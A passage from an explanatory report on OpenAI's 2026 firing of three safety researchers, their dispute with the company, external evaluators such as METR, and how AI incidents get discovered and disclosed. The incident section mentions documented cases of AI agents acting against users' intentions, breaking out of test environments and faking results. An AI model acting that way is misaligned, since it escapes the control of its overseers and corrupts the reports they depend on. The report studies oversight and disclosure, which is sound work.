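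Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking its intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers' open letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that all three researchers deny being the source of a press article about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model.

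OpenAI rejects their account. In a statement published in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It also says that the breach went beyond what their letter described, and that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI gave no further details because it generally keeps employment matters private. That policy is normal, but it means outsiders cannot decide who is right.

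One of Korbak's fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. The agreements OpenAI signed in November with METR and three other external evaluators are some evidence against this, although their terms are narrower than those METR has at Anthropic.

The dispute matters for employee reporting even if OpenAI's account is correct, because investigators like METR depend on staff who know where the records are and what they mean. Without discussing the three cases, OpenAI could make staff less wary of talking to evaluators by publishing clear rules on what they may say.

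The researchers addressed their letter of 8 October to OpenAI's board members and its Safety and Security Committee, among others. The directors received a safety warning from people who knew the systems well, but only after they had left. It is unclear whether the three had tried to reach the directors earlier, or whether any director examined the evidence for the dismissals. The directors could still ask whether the warning about monitoring is correct, since that does not depend on whether the three broke the rules.

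### Incidents that nobody has disclosed

The incidents in the table are a small, selected sample. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Even that list can include only cases that somebody noticed and made public.

This selection could bias the delays in either direction. An incident that a company takes years to discover is not yet in the sample, so the delays of one week and nearly eight weeks at OpenAI may understate how long discovery usually takes. Staff may also catch many problems within minutes and never announce them, which would make the published cases look worse than usual. A board that learned of a danger early and quietly stopped a test would also be missing from the sample.

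The sample is also a poor basis for comparing companies. OpenAI dominates it partly because its agents caused the most serious known incident and partly because it then reviewed billions of old runs and published what it found. A developer that disclosed no incidents in 2026 may have had safer agents or may not have looked for incidents.
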